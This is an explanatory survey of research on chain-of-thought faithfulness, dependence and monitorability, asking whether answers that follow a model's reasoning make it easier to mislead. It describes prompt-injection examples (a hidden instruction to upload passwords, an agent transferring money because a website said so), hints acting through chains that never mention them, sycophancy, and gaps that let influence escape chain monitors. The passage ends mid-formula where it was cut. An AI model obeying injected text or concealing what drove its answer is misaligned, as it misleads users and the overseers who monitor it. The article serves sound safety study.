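# The tension between following one's own reasoning and ignoring irrelevant context in language models

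## Why a model that follows its reasoning might be easier to mislead

A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a language model writes before it gives its answer. If a user asks how many pens are left when a shop opens 12 boxes of 6 and gives 20 away, the model might write that 12 times 6 is 72 and 72 minus 20 is 52, and then answer 52. People first used prompts to get models to write these chains, because models solve more problems when they write out the steps. Developers now train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain before answering. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares the chain in such training to the model's internal activations, since nobody grades the chain directly and training shapes it only through its contribution to a rewarded answer.

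*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes everything a model works from, including its own reasoning, as one stream of text that special tags divide into roles. There are separate roles for the developer's instructions (system), the user's requests (user), material from outside, such as a web page the model has opened (tool), and the model's reasoning. System text outranks user text, and a model should use tool text as information without obeying it. The model can trust and act on text tagged as reasoning.

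Several kinds of text in the stream can mislead a model. A distractor is text that is irrelevant to the task and that nobody planted to do harm, such as a mention in the pen question of the year the shop opened. A hint is a suggested answer, such as a user's remark that it's probably 50. Experimenters add hints to see whether the model follows them and reports doing so. A prompt injection is untrusted text that an attacker writes so that the model will act on it as an instruction, such as a hidden instruction on a web page to upload a file of passwords. A thought injection is a prompt injection written in the style of the model's own reasoning.

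### Why safety researchers want the answer to depend on the chain

The chain of thought is appealing because people can read it. A monitor, usually another language model, can also scan it and flag trouble before the model acts. Korbak and colleagues point out that misbehaving models often state what they are doing, and they give the example of a model that follows an injected instruction and writes, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a brief from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, also lists protection against prompt injection among the possible benefits of monitoring.

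All this is worth much less if the model's answer doesn't come from its reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) discuss the case in which the conclusion is fixed before the model writes any reasoning. Such reasoning doesn't change the answer, so there is no strong reason to expect it to explain where the answer came from. They found that models relied heavily on their written reasoning for some tasks and not at all for others.

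Part of the explanation is the transformer architecture, which nearly all leading language models use. As a transformer processes each token (a word or piece of a word), information moves up through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can get back to the early layers only if the model writes it down and reads it again. A long enough series of steps that build on each other therefore has to pass through the written chain of thought at some point. Korbak and colleagues conclude that on sufficiently hard tasks the model must use this chain as working memory. On easier tasks it may still think out loud, but only from habit. Even on hard tasks, some of the reasoning that matters may not appear in the chain.

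### Three properties that are easy to run together

Dependence is how much the answer changes when someone changes the content of the chain. Faithfulness is how well the chain reflects what produced the answer. Monitorability is how well an observer who reads the chain can predict or detect the behaviour of interest. The direct path is any influence of the prompt on the answer that does not pass through the written chain.

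Take the pens again, with the user's remark that the answer is probably 50, and suppose the model does answer 50. Several different chains could come before that answer:

- The chain works out 52, and the model answers 50 anyway. The hint took the direct path. The answer did not depend on the chain and the chain is unfaithful, yet a monitor can still flag the case because the two numbers disagree.
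- The chain gives 12 times 6 as 70 and so arrives at 50. The answer depends on the chain, since changing 70 to 72 would turn it into 52. But if the hint is what bent the multiplication, the chain omits the real cause, and a monitor on the lookout for flattery of the user finds only a slip in arithmetic.
- The chain notes that the user expects 50 and goes along with it. Now the answer depends on the chain, the chain is faithful, and almost any monitor would catch it.

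Real experiments show the same separation. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a model look for security flaws in code. They found a direction in its internal activations associated with the step where it names a vulnerability. Suppressing that direction changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while suppressing random directions changed 5 to 11. This is some causal evidence that the stated step is connected to the answer. But when a panel of three language-model judges graded the analyses using the code, the chain of thought, the answer and the reference solution, its accuracy was 0.42, lower than the 0.53 it would have scored by always choosing the most common grade.

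The two properties can also respond differently to the same training. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write shorter chains of thought. They measured faithfulness by how much a chain helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions, and monitorability by whether the chain reveals that something added to the prompt changed the answer. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because the models' answers had become less consistent. Monitorability largely persisted, except when the chains were compressed very heavily.

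Researchers often use a model's dependence on its written reasoning as a proxy for faithfulness, and *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* describes the metric from Lanham and colleagues as such a proxy. The proxy is imperfect. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered single steps in a chain and made the model continue from there. They note that when a model is unaffected by the altered step and still gets the right answer, its original chain may have been faithful, because the model may have a robust internal way of solving the problem that doesn't need the written steps.

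### The worry, and the case against it

If developers succeed in making a model's answers almost always follow from its chain of thought, a claim copied into the chain from a hostile web page will influence the answer just as a correct multiplication would. Jia and Mu argue that tool outputs, retrieved documents and adversarial injections all enter through the chain, so whether they alter the output depends on how tightly the chain constrains the answer. *TraceGuard* (2026), which deals with backdoors hidden in a model's reasoning, calls the reasoning process an attack surface, because an attacker who corrupts the intermediate logic can use it to justify a malicious answer.

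Another reason for concern comes from how roles work. A web page arrives under the tool tag, but once the model paraphrases it in its chain, the paraphrase sits under the reasoning tag and may no longer be marked as an outsider's claim. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a small case study that placed the same hint in different locations. Models attributed the resulting choice to the user when the hint was in the user's prompt, but presented it as their own decision when the hint was in the chain. In the main experiment, hints inserted into the chain told models to leave an obvious item out of a list, such as Einstein from the greatest scientists of the 20th century, and the share of answers that included the item fell by 56 to 93 percentage points.

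The danger therefore starts with uptake, when irrelevant or untrusted material enters the reasoning chain and the model reasons from it. Models can't exclude all outside text from their reasoning, since an assistant that looks up a train time has to reason from the timetable. The goal is selectivity, meaning that the answer changes when a relevant step changes but not when someone adds irrelevant text.

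A model that follows its reasoning might instead be harder to mislead. A hint that changes the answer without changing the chain of thought is about the worst case for oversight, because the chain looks clean and no later step can correct the hint's effect. If the answer depended only on the chain, a hint could affect it only through the chain, where a monitor might see the hint and the model might reason its way out of it. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports that under adversarial pressure in a conversation, a reasoning model's chain can keep its conclusion while the final answer gives way. A tighter link between the chain and the answer ought to prevent this failure.

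Making a model's answer depend more on its chain of thought does not necessarily stop the prompt from influencing the answer directly. *CASE* (2026), a proposal for improving faithfulness, treats the shortcut from instruction to answer and the weak dependence of answer on chain as two separate failures. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, define the distinction more formally. They call a chain necessary if changing it changes the answer, and complete if the prompt gives no further information about the answer once you have the chain. Neither property implies the other, so a chain can be necessary and still leave out something in the prompt that affects the answer.

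Another difficulty is that a hint can go through the chain without the chain ever naming it, as with the botched multiplication. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured this by splitting a hint's effect in two. Write x for the question, x_h for the question with the hint, c and c_h for the chains the model writes in each case, and p for the probability it gives to the hinted answer. Then, averaging over questions:

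direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is measured by adding the hint to the question but keeping the chain the model wrote without it. The indirect effect is measured by removing the hint but keeping the chain the model wrote under its influence. When the hint was a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero for every model and task, even though the chains did not mention the hint. Which effect was larger varied by model and task. The models were small (3 to 8 billion parameters) and were not specialised reasoning models, so the proportions may not carry over to current systems, but a hint can surely act through a chain that doesn't mention it in those systems too. A monitor can read the chain, but may not be able to tell that the hint influenced it.

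*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) distinguishes two ways a model can be robust to a misleading cue. The model can state the cue in its chain of thought, where a monitor can act on it, or it can be unaffected by the cue. A model's dependence on its reasoning mostly affects the first kind of robustness. It is still unclear whether that dependence makes the model more or less likely to be swayed by the cue.

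### A piece of bookkeeping

A rough formula makes the disagreement easier to see. It is an illustration and not a result from any experiment:

S ≈ u(1 − r)d + b

Susceptibility, S, is the share of cases in which irrelevant or hostile text spoils the answer. Uptake, u, is the share in which the model takes the text into its chain of thought and reasons from it. Recovery, r, is the share of those cases in which the model still reaches the right answer, either by explicitly rejecting the bad step or by silently working around it. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) studies recovery by disturbing a model's own chain partway through and letting the same model carry on. Dependence, d, here means the chance that the answer follows whatever the chain ends up supporting. The last term, b, is the share of cases in which the text spoils the answer by the direct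 path.

With invented numbers:

| Case | u | r | d | b | Through the chain | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.060 | 0.110 |
| Stronger dependence, direct path nearly closed | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.135 | 0.145 |
| The same, with better recovery | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.054 | 0.064 |

In the middle row, developers have made the change supported by the safety argument, and the model has become easier to mislead. Failures by the direct path have dropped from 5 in 100 cases to 1, but failures through the chain have more than doubled. This trade might be acceptable to someone monitoring the chain, since over 90% of the failures now leave some trace there, but it is worse for a user with no monitor. Better recovery then brings the total number of failures well below where it started.

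The effect on S depends on u(1 − r), the share of cases in which bad material enters the chain and stays uncorrected. Raising d by 0.50 adds half of that product to S, while cutting b from 0.05 to 0.01 subtracts 0.04, so together the changes lower S only when the product is below 0.08. At the starting point it is 0.15, so S rises. With recovery at 0.80 it is 0.06, and the same changes make the model slightly safer, lowering S from 0.074 to 0.064.

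The formula assumes that the rates are small enough to add without accounting for overlap, and that the stages are independent. The second assumption is probably wrong in practice, because a persuasive injection is likely to be both easier to take up and harder to reject. Training that raises dependence may also change recovery in either direction. The model might check its steps more carefully, or it might become less likely to return to the question when the chain has gone wrong. Silent recovery could also be counted twice, because a model that gets the right answer by ignoring a bad chain could count towards high r or low d, and the sum works only if each such case counts once.

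Calculation alone can't settle whether following its reasoning makes a model easier or harder to mislead, and the early measurements are mixed. Jia and colleagues trained models to rely more on their chains of thought when answering. On arithmetic problems with hints in the training data, one of their methods made the model substantially more accurate than ordinary training did when the hint was wrong. On harder mathematics, with hints that appeared only at test time, a model trained with the same method followed wrong hints about as often as before, but its chains of thought were much more likely to show that it was doing so.

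## How to measure whether the written steps determine the answer

The basic method is to change a model's chain of thought and see whether the answer changes too. In 2023, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* introduced four versions of this method. Lanham and colleagues used an assistant model with 175 billion parameters to generate 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice sets.

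- They cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for an answer straight away. If the model already gives its eventual answer, the remaining sentences made no difference. The model may then have settled on its conclusion in advance.
- They put a mistake into one sentence, let the model write the rest of the chain from there, and then asked for the answer. An unchanged answer points to the same thing.
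- They had a language model reword the chain without seeing the question. A fall in accuracy would have suggested that the original wording carried information a human reader couldn't see.
- They replaced the chain with rows of dots, to check whether chains help only by giving the model more room to compute.

Rewording the chains hardly affected accuracy, and replacing them with dots didn't help at all. The effect of cutting the chains varied widely by task. On algebra word problems, the chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% on three sets of school science questions. On seven of the eight tasks, writing a chain changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one, probably because the larger model could often answer without it.

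Answers can also depend heavily on a chain of thought that barely improves accuracy. On a set of logic questions, chains raised accuracy by only one point, but the answers depended on them more than in any other task except algebra.

### Planting an error and making the model continue

Lanham and colleagues asked for the final answer in a separate turn, which gives the model an opening to go back to the question and solve it again. Jia and Mu removed that turn. Their method, continuation-based causal testing, works like this:

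1. The model answers a question. The researchers keep the question only if the answer is right and the chain has at least three steps.
2. They change one step, about a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the chain.
3. They delete everything after the changed step.
4. The model continues from there until it reaches an answer.
5. Simple rules and a second language model, acting as judge, sort the result into one of three outcomes.

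Suppose the changed step in the pen problem reads "12 times 6 is 82". In silent bypass, the model answers 52 without mentioning the error. In self-correction, it writes that 12 times 6 is 72 and then answers 52. In error propagation, it subtracts 20 from 82 and answers 62.

Jia and Mu mainly tested Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, and obtained 21,238 continuations from 7,691 suitable questions. The questions came from GSM8K (school maths word problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). They then repeated the test on two other small models. The table gives the rate of error propagation, with the model's ordinary accuracy in brackets.

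| Questions | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9% (86.5%) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 5.1% (38.5%) |
| MMLU | 22.3% (74.8%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 2.7% (52.4%) |
| BBH | 40.9% (57.9%) | 65.5% (40.1%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma and Llama follow a planted error more often on tasks they are worse at. The first comparison wasn't quite fair, because Jia and Mu had changed numbers and operators in the GSM8K chains but words in the other two sets, for instance by confidently asserting a wrong option. So they ran the missing combinations on Gemma. With both kinds of change, Gemma followed the error more often on the harder task, BBH's multistep arithmetic, than on GSM8K. The rates were 18.6% versus 6.5% for changes in words, and 64.5% versus 3.9% for changed numbers and operators.

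Jia and Mu also fitted a regression to 28,584 continuations. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation the regression explained, and the type of change accounted for 0.8%. The figure for difficulty is probably somewhat too high, because multistep arithmetic had its own top level of difficulty and that level contained only numerical changes. Some of the jump from 18.6% to 64.5% within a single task was therefore probably attributed to difficulty. With all of BBH at one level, difficulty still accounts for 97.1%. MMLU offers clearer evidence, since its questions share a format and Jia and Mu applied the same five kinds of change to all of them. Error propagation on MMLU ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts, although the second figure is based on only 54 continuations.

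The distinction between bypass and self-correction is much less reliable. When the judge relabelled the continuations without error propagation using four differently worded prompts, the share it labelled silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The labels vary for cases like a model that reads "12 times 6 is 82" and then subtracts 20 from 72 without comment, which the judge labels a correction by calculation under one prompt and a bypass under another. Two people who labelled 500 continuations treated such cases as bypass and moved 86 of the 119 supposed self-corrections into that category. The overall self-correction rate of 26.9% is therefore too high.

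The two annotators agreed with each other on every case of error propagation, but not always with the automatic labels. In a random sample of 60 continuations, they found error propagation in 24% of the BBH cases, compared with 44% for the automatic labels. Their figures for MMLU and GSM8K were 15% and zero. The benchmarks stay in the same order, but the differences between them are probably smaller than the table suggests.

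DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, the reasoning-trained model in the comparison, learned from chains written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Jia and Mu attribute its low rates to a habit of self-checking that comes from reinforcement learning. They planted the errors in the numbered steps that the model writes after it has finished thinking, so a simpler possibility is that it copied the correct working from that thinking, if the thinking was still in the context. The sample was also small, at 1,603 continuations, and the model's GSM8K accuracy was far below the roughly 85% in public benchmarks.

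If the difficulty gradient holds, monitoring the chain is a problem on both easy and hard questions. On easy questions, the answer often doesn't come from the chain, so an error there can set off a false alarm and an error-free chain can hide a shortcut. On hard questions, the chain does determine the answer and a monitor can catch a bad step, but Jia and Mu warn that it has to act before the model commits to the result. How much this warning matters depends on the deployment. A monitor that reads the whole chain before an agent's bank transfer goes through can still stop the transfer, but one that reads a chat reply after the user has acted on it is too late to prevent that action.

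### Edits that measure something else

Changing the written steps can change the answer even when the model makes little use of the reasoning in them. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models finished GSM8K chains and corrupted different parts of them. A 3-billion-parameter model turned out to be mostly copying the final line, which stated the answer. Corrupting the last third of the chain lowered its accuracy by 76 points when that line was present, but by only 4 points when the line was removed and all the reasoning was kept.

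Garcia also paired correct reasoning with a wrong final line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, compared with 30% for a 14-billion-parameter model and about 1% for a 32-billion-parameter model, so this weakness may not matter much in large models.

The same habit may affect continuation tests. Jia and Mu tried seven kinds of change on Gemma, and confidently asserting a wrong answer had the highest rate of error propagation, at 36.8%. When they planted assertions like this in Llama's GSM8K chains, 97.7% of the continuations were empty, because Llama treated the assertion as its final answer and stopped. They left those cases out of their headline results.

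A more direct test changes the model's internal state and leaves the text alone. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, built puzzles in which a model follows a chain of two to six facts about invented names. They ran each puzzle twice, the second time with one fact altered so that a particular step gave a different name. Then they copied the activations at that step from the altered run into the same step of the original run. If the model uses the step, its final answer should switch to the name that the altered step implies.

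For Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, this happened 76.9% of the time. Editing the text of the same steps switched the answer 88.2% of the time. The gap was about 20 percentage points on the shortest trails and 7 on the longest. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that scores from text edits are upper bounds, since a model may just be rereading a transcript that now contradicts itself. But part of the gap may come from the limits of their method, because even inserting activations for the altered fact in the prompt switched only 83% of answers.

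The smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, complicates the difficulty gradient because its written steps mattered less on longer problems. They determined the answer in 68.4% of cases on two-step trails but only 29.7% on six-step ones.

Tests that change a single step can also underestimate how much the answer depends on the written steps. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that after an important step is changed, a model can still get the right answer from the other steps. A chain that repeats the same information will therefore seem unimportant when a test changes one sentence at a time, even if the answer depends entirely on the chain.

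### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia and colleagues, whose definitions of necessary and complete chains appeared earlier, measure how information flows through a chain without rewriting its steps. P stands for the prompt, C for the chain and A for the answer.

Sufficiency asks whether the chain contains enough information to determine the answer:

sufficiency = H_q(A | C)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and q is a separate reference model that sees the chain. Lower values are better, and zero means the chain leaves only one possible answer.

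The next two measures use p, the probabilities that the model itself gives to possible answers. Researchers block the model from looking back at either the prompt or the chain while it writes the answer, and see how far the probabilities move:

completeness: KL-DE = D_KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) )

necessity: KL-Nec = D_KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) )

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. A complete chain has a low KL-DE because hiding the prompt barely changes the probabilities when the chain is present, while a necessary chain has a high KL-Nec because hiding the chain changes them a lot.

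If the user suggests 50 pens and the chain works out 52, a model taking a pure shortcut would still answer 50. As an invented example, it might give 50 a probability of 0.9 and 52 a probability of 0.1. Hiding the prompt leaves only the chain's 52, and the probabilities swap, so KL-DE is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. Hiding the chain leaves the hint in place, and the probabilities stay the same, so KL-Nec is zero.

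A different way to get at completeness and necessity is to ask how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token. Let g_t be the size of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to token t, which means roughly how much a tiny nudge to that token's internal representation would affect the answer. Then:

Grad-DE = (sum of g_t over the prompt) / (sum of g_t over prompt, chain and answer)

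Grad-Nec = (sum of g_t over the chain) / (sum of g_t over prompt, chain and answer)

A faithful chain should have a low Grad-DE and a high Grad-Nec. These shares measure only the effects of very small changes, so they may not reflect the effect of replacing a whole step.

Jia and colleagues checked the measures on two models, using difficult science questions where adding a hint had changed the answer. Four language-model judges decided whether each chain acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B's chains did so in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's in 54.3%. Matching the judges' results, entropy and both gradient shares ranked Qwen as the more faithful model, but KL-Nec ranked DeepSeek higher. In another experiment, KL-DE depended heavily on how certain the model already was of its answer. Because of these problems, Jia and colleagues rely mainly on the gradient shares, including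 when they test training methods meant to make answers depend more on the written steps.

A comparison of two models is weak support for any measure, and the yardstick is open to question because whether a model acknowledges a hint is a matter of disclosure. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used a similar yardstick on 12 open reasoning models with up to 685 billion parameters and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, but such rates don't measure whether the answer would change if the chain did. A model can also use its chain even when it could answer from the prompt alone, in which case KL-Nec will be low. So KL-Nec may have correctly measured something other than faithfulness.

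### When resisting an error looks like ignoring the chain

The main weakness of planting errors is that a model can score as less dependent on its reasoning because it corrects them. A planted error is already in the chain, so under the rough formula from the previous section, the share of errors that reach the answer is about (1 − r)d, where r is recovery and d is dependence. A model that hardly uses its chain (d = 0.1) and rarely recovers from errors in it (r = 0.1) has an error propagation rate of 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. A model that nearly always follows its chain (d = 0.9) but fixes nine errors out of ten (r = 0.9) has the same rate, 0.1 × 0.9. A developer who trained models to score higher on this test could therefore teach them to accept mistakes.

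Separating explicit from silent recovery would help, but it wouldn't solve the problem by itself. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) planted a passage of wrong reasoning at the start of the thinking of 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. They count a change of position as coherent if the model says what was wrong with the earlier reasoning, so an open correction passes that part of the test. But they also require the planted passage to change the position taken in either the model's own reasoning or its final answer, compared with an undisturbed run. A model that openly rejects the passage and returns to its original conclusion changes neither, so their formula still counts it as unfaithful.

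Han and colleagues found that adding reinforcement learning to supervised fine-tuning lowered the faithfulness score in two model families, from 60.1% to 46.3% in one and from 61.4% to 50.9% in the other. They suspect that rewards for correct answers encourage incoherent reasoning, and most of the failures they recorded were failures of coherence. But their measure also counts recovering from bad reasoning without saying so as incoherent, so the scores may have fallen partly because the training made the models better at recovering.

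Hiding the chain or deleting a step avoids this problem, because neither introduces an error that the model could disregard. These tests have the opposite bias, since a model that can reach the same answer without the missing text will appear not to have used it.

### Tests on larger models

Most of these results come from open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, partly because researchers can insert text directly into an open model's reasoning. Han and colleagues explain that closed-model services often check that nobody has altered the reasoning. When the researchers put the wrong reasoning into the conversation instead, the models often mistook it for the user's words. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) tried to avoid this problem with o3, o4-mini and two Gemini models by strongly insisting in the prompt that they start from the wrong reasoning.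 A model that complies may just be following instructions, which is a poor guide to how it treats its own mistakes.

Cutting the chain short is easier to do at scale. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (*Reasoning Theater*, 2026) forced DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B to answer at different points in the chain. They also trained probes, small classifiers that predict the final answer from the model's activations. On MMLU, both methods could often identify the final answer near the start of the chain, well before another model could tell it from reading the chain. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy began near chance and rose as the chain went on. The contrast was sharper for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS.

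So the link between difficulty and dependence isn't limited to small models. Still, when a model reaches its answer early, the rest of the chain may matter, since the model may be checking its work. Boppana and colleagues didn't plant errors in the chain, so their results don't show whether this checking has any effect.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 large models in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, the widest survey of closed models here. On GSM8K, deleting a sentence changed the answer 8.8% of the time for GPT-5.4, 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 87.5% for o4-mini. They conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models use their steps.

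The o4-mini results are hard to accept as they stand. When Basu and Chakraborty showed the model a single sentence of its reasoning about whether a film review was positive or negative, it gave its original answer only 1.6% of the time, though guessing would match that answer about half the time. Many of its replies were probably not valid answers, and the test would count those as changed answers. The low figures for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 are more believable, but they could reflect repetition in the chain or questions that the models could answer unaided.

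Basu and Chakraborty also compared dependence with sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what a user suggests. Among 11 models, excluding o4-mini, those that depended more on their steps tended to be more sycophantic, but the correlation (0.53, p = 0.09) was too weak to rule out chance. There were also exceptions, such as Phi-4-reasoning, which had a higher dependence score than DeepSeek-R1 (0.71 versus 0.62, on a scale from 0 to 1) but was sycophantic less often (8.2% of cases versus 21.6%).

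## Training methods that make the answer depend on the reasoning

The 11 models that Basu and Chakraborty compared differ in many ways besides how much they depend on their chain of thought, so the comparison can't show whether that dependence makes a model more sycophantic. Training experiments can test this more directly. Researchers train one copy of a model in the ordinary way and another so that its answers depend more on its chain of thought, then compare the two. They usually do this to make the reasoning more faithful, so there is much less evidence on whether the training also makes the model easier to mislead.

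### Training on chains that lead to a different answer

Paul, West and colleagues (2024) developed an early method, FRODO, in *Making Reasoning Matter*. They first measured how much twelve language models used a chain of reasoning supplied by someone else. GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when the chain supported a different answer. On maths problems, it tended to treat the altered steps as mistakes and carry on with correct ones, which the researchers counted as weak use of the chain. On GSM8K, the altered chains lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 21 points and the older ChatGPT's by 56, so by this measure ChatGPT reasoned more faithfully.

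FRODO splits the work between two small models, with 770 million to 7 billion parameters. One writes the chain, and the other reads the question and the chain and gives the answer. The training of the answering model includes a counterfactual loss:

L_counter = −log P(y_l | x, r_l)

Here x is the question, r_l is a chain that argues for a wrong answer, and y_l is that wrong answer. The loss is low when the model gives y_l a high probability. An ordinary loss does the same for the correct chain and answer. Because the question is the same in both cases, the model has to use the chain to do well on both losses.

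One question is whether members of the Green Party of England and Wales can vote in the USA. According to the correct reasoning chain, people who live in England can't vote in the USA, and according to the counterfactual chain, they can. The model learns to answer no after the first chain and yes after the second.

Paul and colleagues use "robustness" to mean that the answer reliably changes when the chain does, which is nearly the opposite of resistance to misleading text. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, a counterfactual chain lowered FRODO's accuracy by 39.9 points, compared with 32.2 for a similar pair of models trained without the extra losses. On a second set, the drops were 31.2 and 29.2 points. They treat the larger drops as an improvement, but a larger drop also means that an attacker who could write into the chain could mislead the model more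 often. FRODO was also more accurate when it used its own chains, which may explain some of the difference.

FRODO's training included irrelevant chains only for the model that writes the reasoning, which learned to prefer correct chains to both counterfactual and irrelevant ones. Paul and colleagues read 100 chains by hand and found that the relevant share rose from 74% to 77% on one set of questions and from 54% to 59% on another, small gains for a sample of that size. The answering model was never trained on irrelevant chains, so it had no examples of reasoning that it should disregard.

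The training data in *CASE* also include chains that support a wrong answer, with that wrong answer as the target. Other examples have a misleading cue in the question, but the chain is sound and the target is the correct answer. If a user suggests 50 pens and the chain arrives at 52, the model learns to answer 52. If the chain wrongly arrives at 62, the model learns to answer 62. This training should protect against a hint that affects the answer directly rather than through the chain. It does not protect against a false claim that the model has already copied into its chain, because the model has learned to trust whatever the chain contains.

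When the model is in use, *CASE* also blocks attention between the answer and the question. Attention is how a transformer draws information from earlier tokens. Across three models and four benchmarks, the full method improved faithfulness scores by an average of 37% relative to the strongest alternatives. The question can still influence the answer indirectly, because the model had access to it while generating the chain, and the internal states at the chain's tokens may carry information that never appears in the words.

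### Answering from the chain alone

Markovian training removes that leak by taking the question away completely. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, let a model read the question and write a chain, then made it predict the answer from the text of the chain alone. The reward for a chain is:

R = ln π_θ(answer | chain) − ln π′(answer | chain′)

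The first term is the log-probability that the model in training gives to the correct answer after reading its own chain. The second is the log-probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives to the correct answer after reading its own chain for the same question. To take invented numbers, if the probability is 0.8 for the model in training and 0.2 for the frozen copy, the reward is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. A separate penalty keeps the new chains close to the kind of text the original model would write, which discourages the model from writing in a private code.

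The aim is a chain that is both essential and "fragile", so that damaging it makes the answer worse. To test this, Viteri and colleagues trained a matched model that could still see the question while answering. They then damaged both models' chains by deleting tokens, replacing characters or digits, and cutting text from the front or back. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B. Its last column shows how many more points of accuracy the Markovian model lost than the matched model.

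| Questions | Before training | Markovian | Question still visible | Extra loss from damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% | 25.0 |
| MMLU | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% | 4.4 |
| SVAMP (short maths problems) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% | 11.2 |
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% | −1.5 |

Hiding the question lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on average, with most of the drop coming from MMLU and GSM8K. The drop on GSM8K may be due more to the training algorithm than to the missing question, since a variant that left out one part of the learning signal reached 62.2% with the question hidden. All the reasoning chains were short, at 50 to 150 tokens, so the effect could be different for the long chains of current reasoning models.

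Viteri and colleagues also had the models read 200 tokens of a Wikipedia article, write a chain of up to 50 tokens, and predict the next 100 tokens. Damaging the chain lowered the log-probability of the true continuation more for the Markovian model. The gap grew from 0.235 when they damaged 20% of the chain to 0.981 when they damaged all of it.

Addition is the exception in the table. Every digit in a running total matters, and replacing 20% of the characters in the chain eliminated roughly half of each model's correct answers. The model that could see the question did slightly worse than the Markovian one. Viteri and colleagues suggest that the mismatch between intact numbers in the question and garbled sums in the chain may have interfered with its answers.

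Most of these gaps are unsurprising, because a model that can see the question can still use it when its chain is damaged. The comparison changes both the training and whether the model can see the question, so it can't show whether training alone made the model rely more on its chain.

Markovian training has one clear advantage for resistance because it removes the direct path from a hint in the question to the answer, so b in the rough formula is zero. The disadvantage is that the model can no longer check its chain against the question when it answers. Suppose an injected line in the pen problem turns 12 boxes into 13. The model then calculates 78 minus 20 in its chain, and when it answers, it can't see that the shop opened only 12 boxes. It can catch the error only while writing the chain, when the question is still in view.

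Viteri and colleagues tested random damage, which mostly removes information. A fluent false statement adds information that supports a different answer, and a model could be sensitive to one kind of change but fairly resistant to the other.

### Changing what the model learns from an update

Jia and colleagues leave the question visible and the reward unchanged. This sets their approach apart from methods such as Counterfactual Simulation Training, which rewards chains that help another model predict the first one's behaviour and so works on disclosure. In the kind of reinforcement learning they use, the model writes several responses to each prompt, a checker scores them, and an update to the model's weights makes the better ones more likely. Their four methods change only the update:

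- The update mask stops the answer from attending to the prompt during the update, so the model has to draw on the chain to make a good answer likely.
- The gradient mask allows that attention but blocks the learning signal that would pass through it, so the update can't directly strengthen the link from prompt to answer.
- CoT Gradient leaves attention alone and lets only the tokens of the chain contribute directly to changes in the weights.
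- FACT, short for Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training, slightly disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt in the direction that most increases the loss. The model then learns to do well despite the disturbance, which weakens any shortcut that relies on details of the prompt.

CoT Gradient replaces the usual calculation in each linear layer, XW + b, with:

Y = (X ⊙ m)W + (X ⊙ (1 − m)) sg(W) + b

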